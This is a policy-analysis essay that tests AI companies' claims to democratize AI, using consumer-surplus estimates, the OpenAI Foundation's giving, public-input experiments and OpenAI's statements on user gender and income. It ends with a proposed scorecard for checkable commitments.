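The strongest defense of the democratization claim comes from a study of earlier technologies. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of the value of innovation American businesses had kept as extra profit since the late 1940s. An innovator can charge well above its costs until competitors catch up, and after that customers get most of the gain through lower prices. Nordhaus found that innovators had captured only around 3 percent of the total, according to the summary by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*

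If AI follows the same pattern, its developers could become extremely rich while users receive nearly all the value. But 3 percent is an average for a whole economy over half a century, and a company that keeps out competitors can keep a much larger share. Nordhaus also did not examine how the other 97 percent was divided. Customers could receive almost all the value of a technology that does little for people who can't afford it or don't use it.

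Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to measure consumer surplus from generative AI directly. In March 2026 they asked roughly 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. They used the share who refused at each price to draw a demand curve, and estimated from it that the average user would need $124.50. Multiplying by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year, compared with $116 billion in July 2025. Nguyen's web page *What is generative AI worth?*, which updates the series, gives a figure of $183 billion for July 2026. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the latest growth came from new users.

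Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their $172 billion surplus with $14.2 billion of consumer revenue. On those figures, companies received about 8 percent of the combined total, so Scott's condition for failure is far from met. Two of the same economists had earlier estimated a similar split for 2024, with a surplus of $97 billion and American revenue of about $7 billion, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

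The revenue figure is the weakest part of the comparison. It covers the whole world but excludes business customers, and it rests on a forecast that the research firm Gartner published in July 2025. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI alone had annualized revenue of about $50 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Comparing all of that revenue with the American surplus would raise the companies' share to about a fifth. That would overstate OpenAI's share, because much of its revenue comes from businesses and from other countries. It would still understate the industry's share, because it leaves out every other company.

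The trend in companies' share of the value may matter more than its current level. OpenAI put its annualized revenue at slightly more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, so it grew by roughly 150 percent in eleven months, although it was flat over the last two. American consumer surplus grew by 58 percent in the year to July 2026. If revenue keeps growing faster than surplus, that share will rise.

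### How evenly users share the surplus

The surplus is very unevenly distributed among users. In March 2026, the median user would have given up AI for a month for about $11, less than a tenth of the $124.50 average. Twelve percent refused even $500. The researchers capped valuations at $500, so this group contributes about $60 of the average, or about half of the measured surplus. In a smaller survey in December 2024, the median was 52 cents.

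The makeup of this group is somewhat encouraging for the claim. Frequency of use was the strongest predictor of how much people valued AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no systematic relationship between that value and having a college degree, and only a weak one with income. At the median, men valued the tools about $9 a month more than women did. These results cover only people who already use AI, though, and many people don't.

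Surveys like this also don't require anyone to give anything up, so people may exaggerate or guess. Dollars are an awkward way to compare benefits across income groups. A poor tenant might accept $50 to go without a tool she badly needs because the money would pay for her groceries, while a rich tenant might refuse $500 to go without a tool he merely likes.

Some of the surplus may also be temporary. OpenAI and several of its competitors have spent more than they earned, so investors have in effect subsidized their users. If those investors later want a return, the companies could raise prices, add advertising or cut back free plans, and some of the consumer surplus would become revenue.

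### Concentration in chips and data centers

Sales and computing power are far more concentrated than the benefits to users.

| Part of the industry | Who leads | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Machines for making the most advanced chips | ASML, the only supplier | Netherlands |
| Manufacturing the most advanced chips | TSMC, with roughly nine-tenths of production | Mostly Taiwan |
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, with revenue of about $216 billion in the year to January 2026 | California |
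| Large AI computing clusters | American companies, followed by Chinese ones | About three-quarters of known capacity in the United States and 15 percent in China |
| Selling access to models | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others | California |

The figures for computing clusters are Epoch AI's estimates from May 2025, and they cover only a fraction of the world's AI chips. Researchers at Oxford found that year that only 32 countries had data centers specialized for AI. A start-up in any other country has to rent its computing power from abroad.

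Scott's phrase about the West Coast describes chip design and model development well, but it leaves out Taiwan and the Netherlands. A high share of revenue is also different from a high share of profit. Much of the money people pay OpenAI goes to cloud companies and chip suppliers.

Nvidia is therefore a better test of Nordhaus's pattern than OpenAI. It kept more than half of its revenue as profit, about $120 billion of $216 billion, and its margin was about the same the year before. In Nordhaus's account, competition erodes such profits. If Nvidia's margin is still this high in five years, there would be reason to doubt that AI is following the usual pattern, at least in chips. If rivals such as Google's own chips bring the margin down, the defense of the claim becomes much stronger.

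### The Windfall Clause

Companies could also commit in advance to give away part of any enormous profit, as Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020 with the Windfall Clause.

Suppose world output is $120 trillion a year, and a company promises to donate 20 percent of its profits above 1 percent of world output. The threshold is $1.2 trillion, about ten times Nvidia's profit in the year to January 2026. The company would owe nothing on a profit of $1.1 trillion. If its profit were $2 trillion, it would owe 20 percent of the $800 billion above the threshold, which is $160 billion, or $20 for each of 8 billion people. It would keep the other $1.84 trillion.

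The high threshold makes the promise easy to sign because nobody expects to owe anything soon. A company that doesn't know whether it will win the race also has less reason to resist than one that has already won. Unlike a mission statement, the clause would bind the company by contract. Seger and colleagues explain that a fund called the Distributor would receive the money and spend it on welfare projects by making grants, building infrastructure or passing money to governments.

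The threshold is also the clause's main weakness. Five companies each earning 0.9 percent of world output would together make $5.4 trillion and owe nothing. A company could also stay under the limit by spending its profits on more data centers or by moving profits to a related firm. Tax law has solutions to most of these problems, such as treating related firms as one. But no leading AI company appears to have signed such a clause, so for now it is more useful as a standard for judging vague promises about shared prosperity than as a source of money.

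Seger and colleagues also discuss taxes and ordinary philanthropy. A tax doesn't require a company's consent, but a country can normally tax only what falls within its jurisdiction, and most countries have no leading AI company. Philanthropy can cross borders, but donors decide how much to give and to whom.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is the largest existing attempt to share the gains of an AI company. Its 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion when the company restructured in October 2025. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

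The foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price is above that level, the more shares the foundation gets. OpenAI was valued at about $500 billion in 2025, so it would have to be worth something like $5 trillion before the warrant added anything.

Under OpenAI's old cap on investors' profits, everything above the cap would have gone to the nonprofit, much like a Windfall Clause with a rate of 100 percent. The new arrangement gives the foundation a stake in the company, which is worth more to it than the old one if OpenAI does moderately well and probably much less if OpenAI does spectacularly well. A stake has one advantage over a clause based on profits, because the foundation benefits from any increase in OpenAI's value and the company can't avoid sharing that gain by reinvesting its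 earnings.

OpenAI's foundation held a stake and rights to further shares worth about $167 billion on December 31, 2025, making it the largest American charity by assets, according to *New York Times* reporting on a tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held.

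That comparison is a little unfair for 2025, since the OpenAI Foundation began the year with only about $14 million and received its stake in late October. Its giving has also grown. It approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months of 2026 and had paid out several hundred million dollars by early December, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The foundation has pledged $25 billion for curing diseases and for resilience against the risks of AI.

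Private foundations in the United States generally have to spend about 5 percent of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion on assets of $167 billion. The rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it isn't legally a private foundation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy points out that most of the foundation's wealth is in shares, not cash. Selling a large block quickly could lower the share price. But the foundation appoints OpenAI's board through special voting rights, so it could probably sell some shares without giving up control.

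According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the first large round of grants gave $40.5 million to 208 community organizations, all in the United States, to spend as they liked. They received an average of about $195,000 each. Grants to American community groups can't do much for "all of humanity", although medical research could eventually help people everywhere.

The recipients have little control over the money that remains. Fortune (2026) reported that an advisory board that included the labor leader Dolores Huerta urged OpenAI to give the nonprofit far more resources and to consult communities widely about its grants. OpenAI increased the nonprofit's resources on a very large scale, but it is harder to verify whether it consulted communities widely. Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition of critics, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the foundation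 was just "a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

### Two indicators for profits

One indicator based on Scott's standard is companies' share of the sum of their profits and consumer surplus. Researchers would need to calculate it every year, using revenue, costs and surplus from the same country and period, which nobody has yet done for AI. If "bulk" means more than half, the industry fails the standard when companies' share exceeds 50 percent. Current estimates suggest the share is well below that in the United States. All the estimates so far are American, so a separate figure for poorer countries would be at least as informative.

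If a company promises to share its gains, assessors should also measure how much money leaves its control. For OpenAI, the measure could be the foundation's annual cash payments as a percentage of its assets, with payments that benefit people outside the United States reported separately. Pledges and the value of the foundation's stake in the company should not count, because that money has not reached anyone yet.

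### Experiments in public input

OpenAI said in its 2026 principles that AI labs should not make the key decisions alone. AI companies have tried several ways of consulting the public, most of them before OpenAI published those principles.

In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI program gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic methods for deciding how AI should behave. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. The winners tried video discussions, online voting and other methods on questions such as how a chatbot should talk about public figures or handle disputed topics. Several teams found that people's views changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. OpenAI had said from the start that the results would not be binding. Afterward it set up a small team to collect public input.

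Anthropic went further in the same year with Collective Constitutional AI, which it ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population, submitted 1,127 proposed rules for a chatbot and cast more than 38,000 votes on one another's proposals. Researchers combined the popular proposals into a public constitution, which overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own.

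The team then trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public version showed less social bias. Anthropic did not sell the public version, but when it released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities. This is one of the few cases where an outsider can trace a suggestion from the public into a product.

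Meta has run the largest discussions. It worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab to bring together about 6,000 people from 32 countries in 2022 to discuss harassment in virtual reality, and 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States in 2023 to discuss chatbots. Participants read balanced briefings, talked in small groups, questioned experts and answered the same survey before and after. Stanford published the results, but it is difficult to trace a particular change in Meta's chatbots to them. In 2025 the lab worked with several companies, including Meta, to organize a similar forum on AI agents.

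OpenAI tried again in August 2025, when it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible answers from its models. Their preferences mostly matched the Model Spec, the document that describes how OpenAI's models should behave. Where they differed, OpenAI revised the document in some places and declined or postponed changes in others.

### Consultation and power

In 1969, Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on public participation in rebuilding poor neighborhoods, published a useful scale for assessing such participation. She had seen officials hold meetings, collect opinions and then do what they had already planned. Her "ladder of citizen participation" has eight rungs. On the bottom two (manipulation and therapy), officials try to persuade people or "cure" them of their complaints. On the next three (informing, consultation and placation), people can hear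 and be heard, but officials still decide. Citizens have some power over the result only on the top three rungs (partnership, delegated power and citizen control).

| Process | Who took part | Effect on the product | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs, 2023 | Ten grant-winning teams and the people they recruited | None directly | Consultation |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | An experimental model, then one principle in Claude 3 | Consultation |
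| Meta's forum on chatbots, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | No change that outsiders can clearly trace | Consultation |
| OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec, 2025 | More than 1,000 people worldwide | Some revisions to the document | Consultation |

None of the four reaches the top three rungs, because in each case the company chose the question and could ignore the answer. No company asked participants whether to release a model, what to charge for it or who should receive the profits. The company had already decided to build the product, and participants discussed how it should behave.

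Consultation can still be worthwhile. A company that wants to know how people in Brazil feel about chatbots that imitate humans will learn more from a few hundred Brazilians than from its own staff. Seger and colleagues argue that a representative sample has a better claim to speak for the public than volunteers do, because people who volunteer for such exercises tend to have unusually strong interests in them. But the company doesn't have to follow the advice, even when the sample is representative.

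Facebook once came closer to sharing power. In 2009 it promised that a vote on its policies would be binding if at least 30 percent of active users took part. In December 2012 it proposed several changes, including an end to the votes. About 670,000 people voted, and 88 percent opposed the changes. Facebook had about a billion users, so a binding result would have needed some 300 million votes, and the company abolished the system. Users formally had delegated power, but the threshold was so high that they could hardly ever use it. A randomly chosen assembly avoids this problem because it doesn't need millions of people to take part.

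### The argument against democratizing AI

Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, thinks this kind of participation is the wrong goal. In an article first published in 2022, he gave five reasons for opposing the idea that more people should take part in more decisions about AI.

People can demand a democratic say when someone exercises political authority over them, as a government does when it taxes or imprisons. Himmelreich argues that most uses of AI don't involve such authority, so nobody owes the public a vote on them. Where AI does raise public questions, legislatures, courts and agencies already have the job of answering them, and a parallel system would be redundant. Participation also takes time, which better-off people can spare more easily, so it can create new injustices. People who are asked about one technology may overlook its effects on everything else.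 Participation is also a poor remedy for the harms that motivate many of its supporters. For example, a majority vote may not help a minority that an algorithm discriminates against.

He would rather make existing government institutions more democratic, for example by improving how agencies make and justify their decisions. He does not conclude that companies should decide alone.

One reply is that the biggest AI companies have something close to political authority. If a few companies decide what hundreds of millions of people can ask, learn or build, it becomes harder to tell a private choice from a public rule. Altman's warnings about concentrated power support this reply. The reply is more convincing for the most capable general-purpose models than for a program that recommends films.

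Existing institutions also have limits. Seger and colleagues note that these institutions can get stuck in political disputes and that their authority stops at the border. Kenyans, for example, cannot vote for the American officials who regulate OpenAI. Many people would also not want a government to make some decisions, such as how a chatbot should discuss religion or a president. An assembly that advises a company could help with such decisions, and organizers can address Himmelreich's objection about time by paying participants. The companies' spending on lobbying is another reason not to assume that existing institutions are neutral.

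The record so far still favors Himmelreich on one important point. The elected attorneys general of California and Delaware had more effect on OpenAI than all the public-input experiments together, since the company abandoned its original restructuring plan after discussions with them. The Commerce Department forced an Anthropic model off the market in June 2026, and no citizens' assembly has come close to doing that. But that episode also shows why Himmelreich wants better procedures, since an agency can have the power to block a model without giving the public any say in whether it should.

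The two positions are compatible in practice. A legislature could require a company to put certain questions to a randomly chosen assembly and publish a reasoned reply, and a regulator could enforce this. The assembly would offer informed opinions from people whom lobbyists have not reached, backed by the authority of ordinary institutions.

### Two indicators for decisions

The simplest indicator of shared governance is the number of decisions that a public process changed or blocked. For this count to be meaningful, the company should publish its plan before it consults the public. Otherwise, it can claim afterward that it had been undecided.

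Public agreement with a company's plan should not count as influence over it. Suppose a company runs ten consultations. The public supports its plan in eight and opposes it in two, and the company changes its plan in one of those two. It could report that it acted in line with public opinion nine times out of ten. But it would have made the same decisions in the eight cases of agreement without consulting anyone, so the informative figure is one out of two. OpenAI's finding that people mostly agreed with its Model Spec is reassuring about the document, but it is not evidence that the public had any power over it.

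A company that asks only about minor matters can still do well on this count, so assessors need a second measure. They could list the company's most important decisions in a year, such as releasing a model, restricting it, changing the free plan, moving the threshold for a safety test or rewriting the mission, and record whether anyone outside the company had the right to stop each one. OpenAI's 2025 agreements with state officials provide some checks on releases and changes of mission, but none on changes to the free plan, which probably affect the most people.

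## How can one company's claim be tested from start to finish?

In a policy agenda dated June 3, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had "as many women as men using our tools" and that more of its users earned under $100,000 than over, "mirroring the broader global workforce". It offered both statements as evidence of its commitment to wide access but gave no source or definitions. The statements are still more precise than most democratization claims, and outsiders have collected data relevant to each.

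The table puts them into the five-part form for a testable claim.

| Blank | Gender | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Which ability? | Using OpenAI's tools | Using OpenAI's tools |
| For whom? | Women | People earning under $100,000 |
| Compared with whom? | Men | People earning more, and the global workforce |
| By when? | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Measured how? | Not stated | Not stated |

Both statements are about use, so neither could show what people achieve with ChatGPT. "Using" might mean once a year or every day. "Tools" covers more than ChatGPT, since OpenAI also sells the coding agent Codex and products for companies and schools.

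### Inferring gender from first names

OpenAI does not ask users for their gender, so *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) inferred it from first names. The team of OpenAI economists and David Deming of Harvard compared users' names with several datasets, including the US government's list of popular baby names (Harvard Gazette, 2025). In its later data releases, OpenAI counts a name only if more than 95 percent of the people who have it are of one gender, a rule that would probably include Maria and exclude Robin.

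| Date | Share with typically feminine names | Share of what? |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | About 20% | Weekly users |
| January 2024 | 37% | Users |
| July 2024 | 42.2% | Messages |
| July 2025 | 52% | Users |
| September 2026 | 51.8% | Messages |

The 2023 user figure comes from the Harvard Gazette, and the other two come from OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. The message figures come from Signals, OpenAI's public dataset, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*.

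Women's share of messages can differ from their share of users. If 48 women send 11 messages each and 52 men send 10 each, women send slightly more than half of the messages but are a minority of users. The claim is about users, so the best company evidence for it is OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), which reports that over half of the users whose gender OpenAI could infer had feminine names.

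An independent survey supports the claim for one country. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) found that 44 percent of American men and 44 percent of American women ever use ChatGPT. Pew asked people directly, so its result does not depend on names.

The biggest weakness of the name method is that it leaves out users whose names it can't classify. Suppose OpenAI can classify 60 percent of its users, and 52 percent of those are women. If women are only 40 percent of the users it can't classify, they are 47 percent of all users, and the claim is false. OpenAI has not said what share of names it can classify worldwide. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) omits countries where at least half of active users have names that fit neither group, so in some countries the share is half or less.

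A worldwide average also hides large differences between countries. The same page lists Brazil and Poland among the countries where feminine names are furthest ahead, and Pakistan, Bangladesh and Mali among those where masculine names are. In India, one of ChatGPT's largest markets, slightly less than 60 percent of users whose names can be classified have masculine names, according to OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026). A claim of equal numbers worldwide can be true even if women in South Asia are well behind.

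The data also exclude Codex and the products for companies and schools. If more men than women use Codex, which seems likely for a programming tool, the gender balance across all of OpenAI's "tools" is less even than on ChatGPT. The claim is probably true of individual ChatGPT accounts, but OpenAI has published too little to support the broader wording.

Equal numbers of women and men would not "mirror" the global workforce either, because women are only about 40 percent of it, so OpenAI's wording understates its own figures on this point.

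### Why a majority under $100,000 proves little

Very few people earn more than $100,000 a year, so a service can have most of its users below that line and still reach a much larger share of the people above it. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 percent of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers, or 72 million people, earn more than $100,000. A service has 50 million users, and 40 percent of them are high earners. It therefore reaches 20 million high earners, which is 28 percent of that group, and 30 million other workers, which is less than 1 percent of the rest. High earners are about 33 times as likely to use the service, yet the company could truthfully announce that most of its users earn less than $100,000.

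ChatGPT has too many users to be that unequal. OpenAI reported more than 1 billion in August, according to IT之家's *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026). On the same assumption about incomes, even if every high earner in the world used ChatGPT, they would make up at most about 7 percent of its users. OpenAI's statement would be false only if roughly 500 million ChatGPT users earned more than $100,000.

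Income data suggest that there aren't that many high earners. The World Inequality Report 2022 estimated that the richest tenth of the world's adults had an average income of about $122,000 in 2021, after adjusting for differences in prices. A few very high incomes raise that average, so most people in the top tenth had less, and probably fewer than 5 percent of all adults had more than $100,000. These estimates include income from property and cover adults who don't work, so they are only a rough guide to earnings. But even if 5 percent of workers earned more than $100,000, that would be only 180 million people. OpenAI's statement is almost certainly true, but it would have been true however unevenly ChatGPT had spread among everyone else.

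The $100,000 line is more informative in the United States, where about half of adults live in households with incomes of at least that much. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed about 5,000 American adults in March and April 2026. The table compares the household incomes of weekly users with those of all adults.

| Household income | All adults | Weekly ChatGPT users | Weekly Meta AI users |
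|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 24% | 17% | 32% |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 26% | 23% | 31% |
| $100,000 or more | 50% | 60% | 37% |

Richer households have a representation ratio of 1.2 among ChatGPT users, compared with about 0.7 for households earning under $50,000. The Decoder reports that 37 percent of people in the richer households used ChatGPT weekly, which implies a rate of roughly 24 percent for everyone else.

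This does not refute OpenAI's statement about earnings, even for the United States, because two people who live together and earn $55,000 each have a household income of $110,000, though neither earns more than $100,000. It does count against the word "mirroring", since ChatGPT's American users are richer than Americans in general. Similarly, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) found that 66 percent of upper-income adults use chatbots of some kind, compared with 41 percent of lower-income adults.

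OpenAI could settle the question by publishing more about its users' incomes. The breakdowns in the Signals files include country, age, first name, subscription plan and US state, but not income, according to Rijo's article. The company would need to explain how it learned people's incomes, how many users it asked and how many answered. It would also need to say whether it meant personal or household income, and whether it converted currencies at market rates or adjusted for local prices.

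A fixed line in dollars is a poor choice for a worldwide comparison. It would be better to divide each country's earners into five equal groups, from poorest to richest, and report the share of users from each. "Mirroring" would then mean that each group supplies about a fifth of the users who have earnings.

### Meta's promise to billions

Zuckerberg's August essay for Meta promised "free versions that will be accessible to billions of people". Nobody can yet say whether Meta will keep this promise, but assessors can decide now what would count as breaking it.

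The weakest word in the promise is "accessible", because Meta could keep the promise immediately by adding a button for a mediocre assistant to WhatsApp, which it owns and which has more than 2 billion users, even if nobody pressed it. WhatsApp has already had a Meta assistant for some time, and Zuckerberg said in May 2025 that a billion people a month were using Meta AI. Without a baseline, Meta could take credit in 2028 for access it had already provided in 2025.

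The table gives one possible test, which Meta has not agreed to.

| Part of the test | One possible version |
|---|---|
| Ability | Getting everyday tasks done with a personal agent, such as correcting a wrong bill or getting a landlord to make a repair |
| People | At least 2 billion adults, half of them outside high-income countries |
| Baseline | What a random sample of those people can do with Meta's free assistant now |
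| Date | August 10, 2028, two years after the essay |
| Quality floor | In the user's own language and at busy times, the free agent does at least as well as Meta's best paid agent did six months earlier |
| Failure | Fewer than 2 billion adults can use a free agent that meets the floor, or the sample gets no more tasks done than at the baseline |

Two billion is the smallest number that "billions" can mean. The quality floor refers to busy times because Meta plans to auction extra computing power. If paying customers bid most when capacity is scarce, free users may get a slower or weaker agent at those times, and a test run when demand is low would miss it. An assessor should also record what people pay each hour, because auction prices rise when more people bid, even though Zuckerberg writes that the auction will "guarantee" everyone "the lowest price possible".

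The baseline is the most urgent part of the test. Companies regularly replace their models, and once Meta retires its current assistant, nobody will be able to measure what people could do with it. Researchers would have to give the sample its first set of tasks soon and a comparable set in 2028.

Meta might object that two years is too short, since Zuckerberg expects superintelligence only "in the next few years", and could reasonably ask for 2030 instead. The exact date matters less than choosing it before anyone knows the result.

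Meta has one clear advantage over OpenAI. In Epoch AI's survey, people from households under $50,000 were a larger share of Meta AI's weekly users than of American adults, probably because Meta AI comes with apps they already have. This reach makes Meta's promise of wide access fairly believable, but it doesn't show how good the AI those people get will be.

### Who should hold the data?

Companies have the most detailed records of what people do with their products. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of what they can publish. Anyone may download and reuse it, and Rijo went through all 24 of its spreadsheets. The spreadsheets summarize a million messages a month over 27 months, ten times the monthly number in the first version. OpenAI also publishes the instructions it gave the model that sorted the messages, so other researchers can criticize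 them.

OpenAI still decides what to measure, and it made a claim about income without publishing any data on it. The files also leave out people who deleted their accounts or refused to let OpenAI train on their data. OpenAI adds random noise to the figures so that nobody can trace a single message, which is sensible but makes figures for small groups less precise.

Researchers could learn more if companies let them link usage to other records under strict privacy rules. Humlum and Vestergaard did something similar in Denmark by linking a survey to government data on pay. Chatterji and colleagues have already related ChatGPT use to people's education and occupations, so linking usage to income should also be feasible.

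Surveys include people who don't use AI, which is necessary for calculating a rate of use. Respondents also report their income and gender directly. The main weakness of surveys is that people misremember or exaggerate. Epoch AI checked for this by asking about a made-up service, "Clarity AI", and removed 43 people who claimed to use it. Surveys can also be too small for detailed comparisons. Pew's survey of 5,119 people had a margin of error of 1.6 points overall but 4.9 points for Black adults.

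Payment records don't depend on people's memories. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) examined card transactions by 174 million American consumers in *Competition in Generative AI* and found that 2.9 percent were paying for a major AI service in April 2026. People earning more than $200,000 were 1.7 times as likely to pay as those earning less than $50,000. But card records leave out people on free plans, who are the main concern of a claim about wide access.

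An auditor could check a company's published figures against its private records without releasing anyone's data. There is a precedent in newspapers, which charged advertisers according to circulation and often exaggerated it. In 1914, advertisers and publishers founded the Audit Bureau of Circulations to check the numbers. Audits did not end the cheating, and the New York newspaper *Newsday* admitted in 2004 that it had inflated its sales. But the bureau gave everyone a common definition of a sold copy, whereas AI companies still have no common definition of a user.

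It would probably be best for companies to report how much people use their products, an auditor to check the reports, and national statistical offices to find out who the users are. An office that already surveys workers every month could also ask whether people used AI in the past week, on how many days, and which service they used.

### How companies can game an indicator

Once a company knows that others will judge it by a number, it can improve the number without improving anything else. The easiest way is to loosen the definition of a user. In 2013 Google announced that 540 million people a month were using its social network, Google+. That figure included people who used its features inside other Google products, and only 300 million visited the network's own stream of posts. When Google announced in 2018 that it would close the network for consumers, it disclosed that 90 percent of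 visits lasted less than five seconds.

Counting infrequent users can also hide a gap between groups. In Pew's survey, 50 percent of American men and 47 percent of women ever use chatbots, but 27 percent of men and 20 percent of women use them daily. A company that counted any use in the past month could report that the gender gap had nearly closed, even though men were still about a third more likely to use chatbots every day. Companies should report monthly, weekly and daily use together, because it is hard to make all three misleading in the same way.

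Another method is to report growth without the starting point. OpenAI wrote in its summary of Chatterji and colleagues' paper that adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. A high growth rate can reflect a low starting point, as with Laos on Microsoft's list of fast-growing economies, so a reader also needs to know the adoption levels in both groups of countries.

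A company can also choose a threshold that guarantees a favorable result, such as an income of $100,000 when few people in the world earn that much, or compare totals instead of rates. In the same policy agenda, OpenAI claimed to have more users both under and over 30 than any other AI platform. A big enough company could truthfully claim this even if hardly any older people used its products.

A communications team that publishes only the three most flattering of 20 true statistics will produce much the same result as one that sets out to mislead. In both cases, the remedy is to set the definitions before collecting the data. If a company later changes a definition, it should publish both the old and new series for at least a year, so that readers can see how much of any improvement came from the change.

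### Puffery and checkable claims

US advertising law distinguishes factual claims from puffery, which is boasting so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own, because it was a matter of opinion. But Papa John's had also run advertisements comparing its sauce and dough with those of its rival Pizza Hut, and the court found that in that context the slogan became a misleading statement of fact. Pizza Hut still lost because it had not shown that the slogan affected what customers bought.

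The Federal Trade Commission enforces the law against deceptive advertising and requires companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a "broadly democratized technology" is probably puffery, but its claim to have as many women as men among its users is factual, because someone could count them. Meta's phrase "exceptionally capable personal agent" is probably puffery too, but "free" and "billions" can be checked. Breaking a promise is not necessarily deceptive, so a regulator would usually have to show that Meta never intended to keep its promise or had no reasonable basis for making it.

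OpenAI made its statements in a document aimed at policymakers, so a court might not treat them as advertising. But California's Supreme Court held in 2002 that Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case without ruling on it, and the parties settled. Even if the same reasoning applied to OpenAI, a false figure might not matter enough to customers to be illegal, because few people choose a chatbot by the gender of its other users.

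Investors might care more, since OpenAI is preparing to go public. If the company repeats a claim about its users in the document it gives investors, investors can sue if the claim is false and would have mattered to their decision.

The law therefore makes vague claims safer than precise ones. A company runs almost no legal risk by saying only that it "empowers everyone", but it can turn out to be wrong if it publishes a number. Assessors should instead give a company some credit for a checkable statement, such as OpenAI's sentence about women and men, even if part of it turns out to be false.

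### A scorecard

The *OpenAI Report Card* mentioned earlier shows how outsiders can judge a company against commitments it has already accepted. The critics who wrote it graded OpenAI on its 2025 agreement with California, which set a deadline for appointing another independent director to the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that the company had met the minimum requirements "but not the intent". Both judgments may be right, but only the first rests on a fixed standard. A scorecard is more useful if it records the literal result separately from the assessor's opinion.

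The template below has six entries for each claim. The thresholds are suggestions for a future test, and the verdicts are provisional because they use data published before anyone set a threshold.

| Entry | What to write | OpenAI on gender | OpenAI on income | Meta on free versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The exact words and the date | "as many women as men using our tools", June 3, 2026 | Users' incomes are "mirroring the broader global workforce", June 3, 2026 | "accessible to billions of people", August 10, 2026 |
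| Indicator | A number that would come out differently if the claim were false | Women's share of weekly users across all OpenAI products | Share of users with earnings who come from each fifth of earners, by country | Adults who can use a free agent that meets the quality floor |
| Source | Who collects the data and who checks them | Surveys that ask people their gender, plus audited company records | Labor-force surveys in ten large countries | Independent trials, plus audited company records |
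| Threshold fixed in advance | A number and a date | At least 48% in June 2027 | Between 16% and 24% from every fifth in June 2027 | 2 billion by August 10, 2028, with more tasks done than at the baseline |
| Verdict | Met, not met or not enough evidence | Probably met for individual ChatGPT accounts, not enough evidence for other products | Not enough evidence worldwide, probably not met in the United States | Not yet due |
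| Confidence | High if independent sources agree, medium if outsiders can partly check the company's data, low if there is only the company's word | Medium | Low worldwide, medium in the United States | None until the first results |
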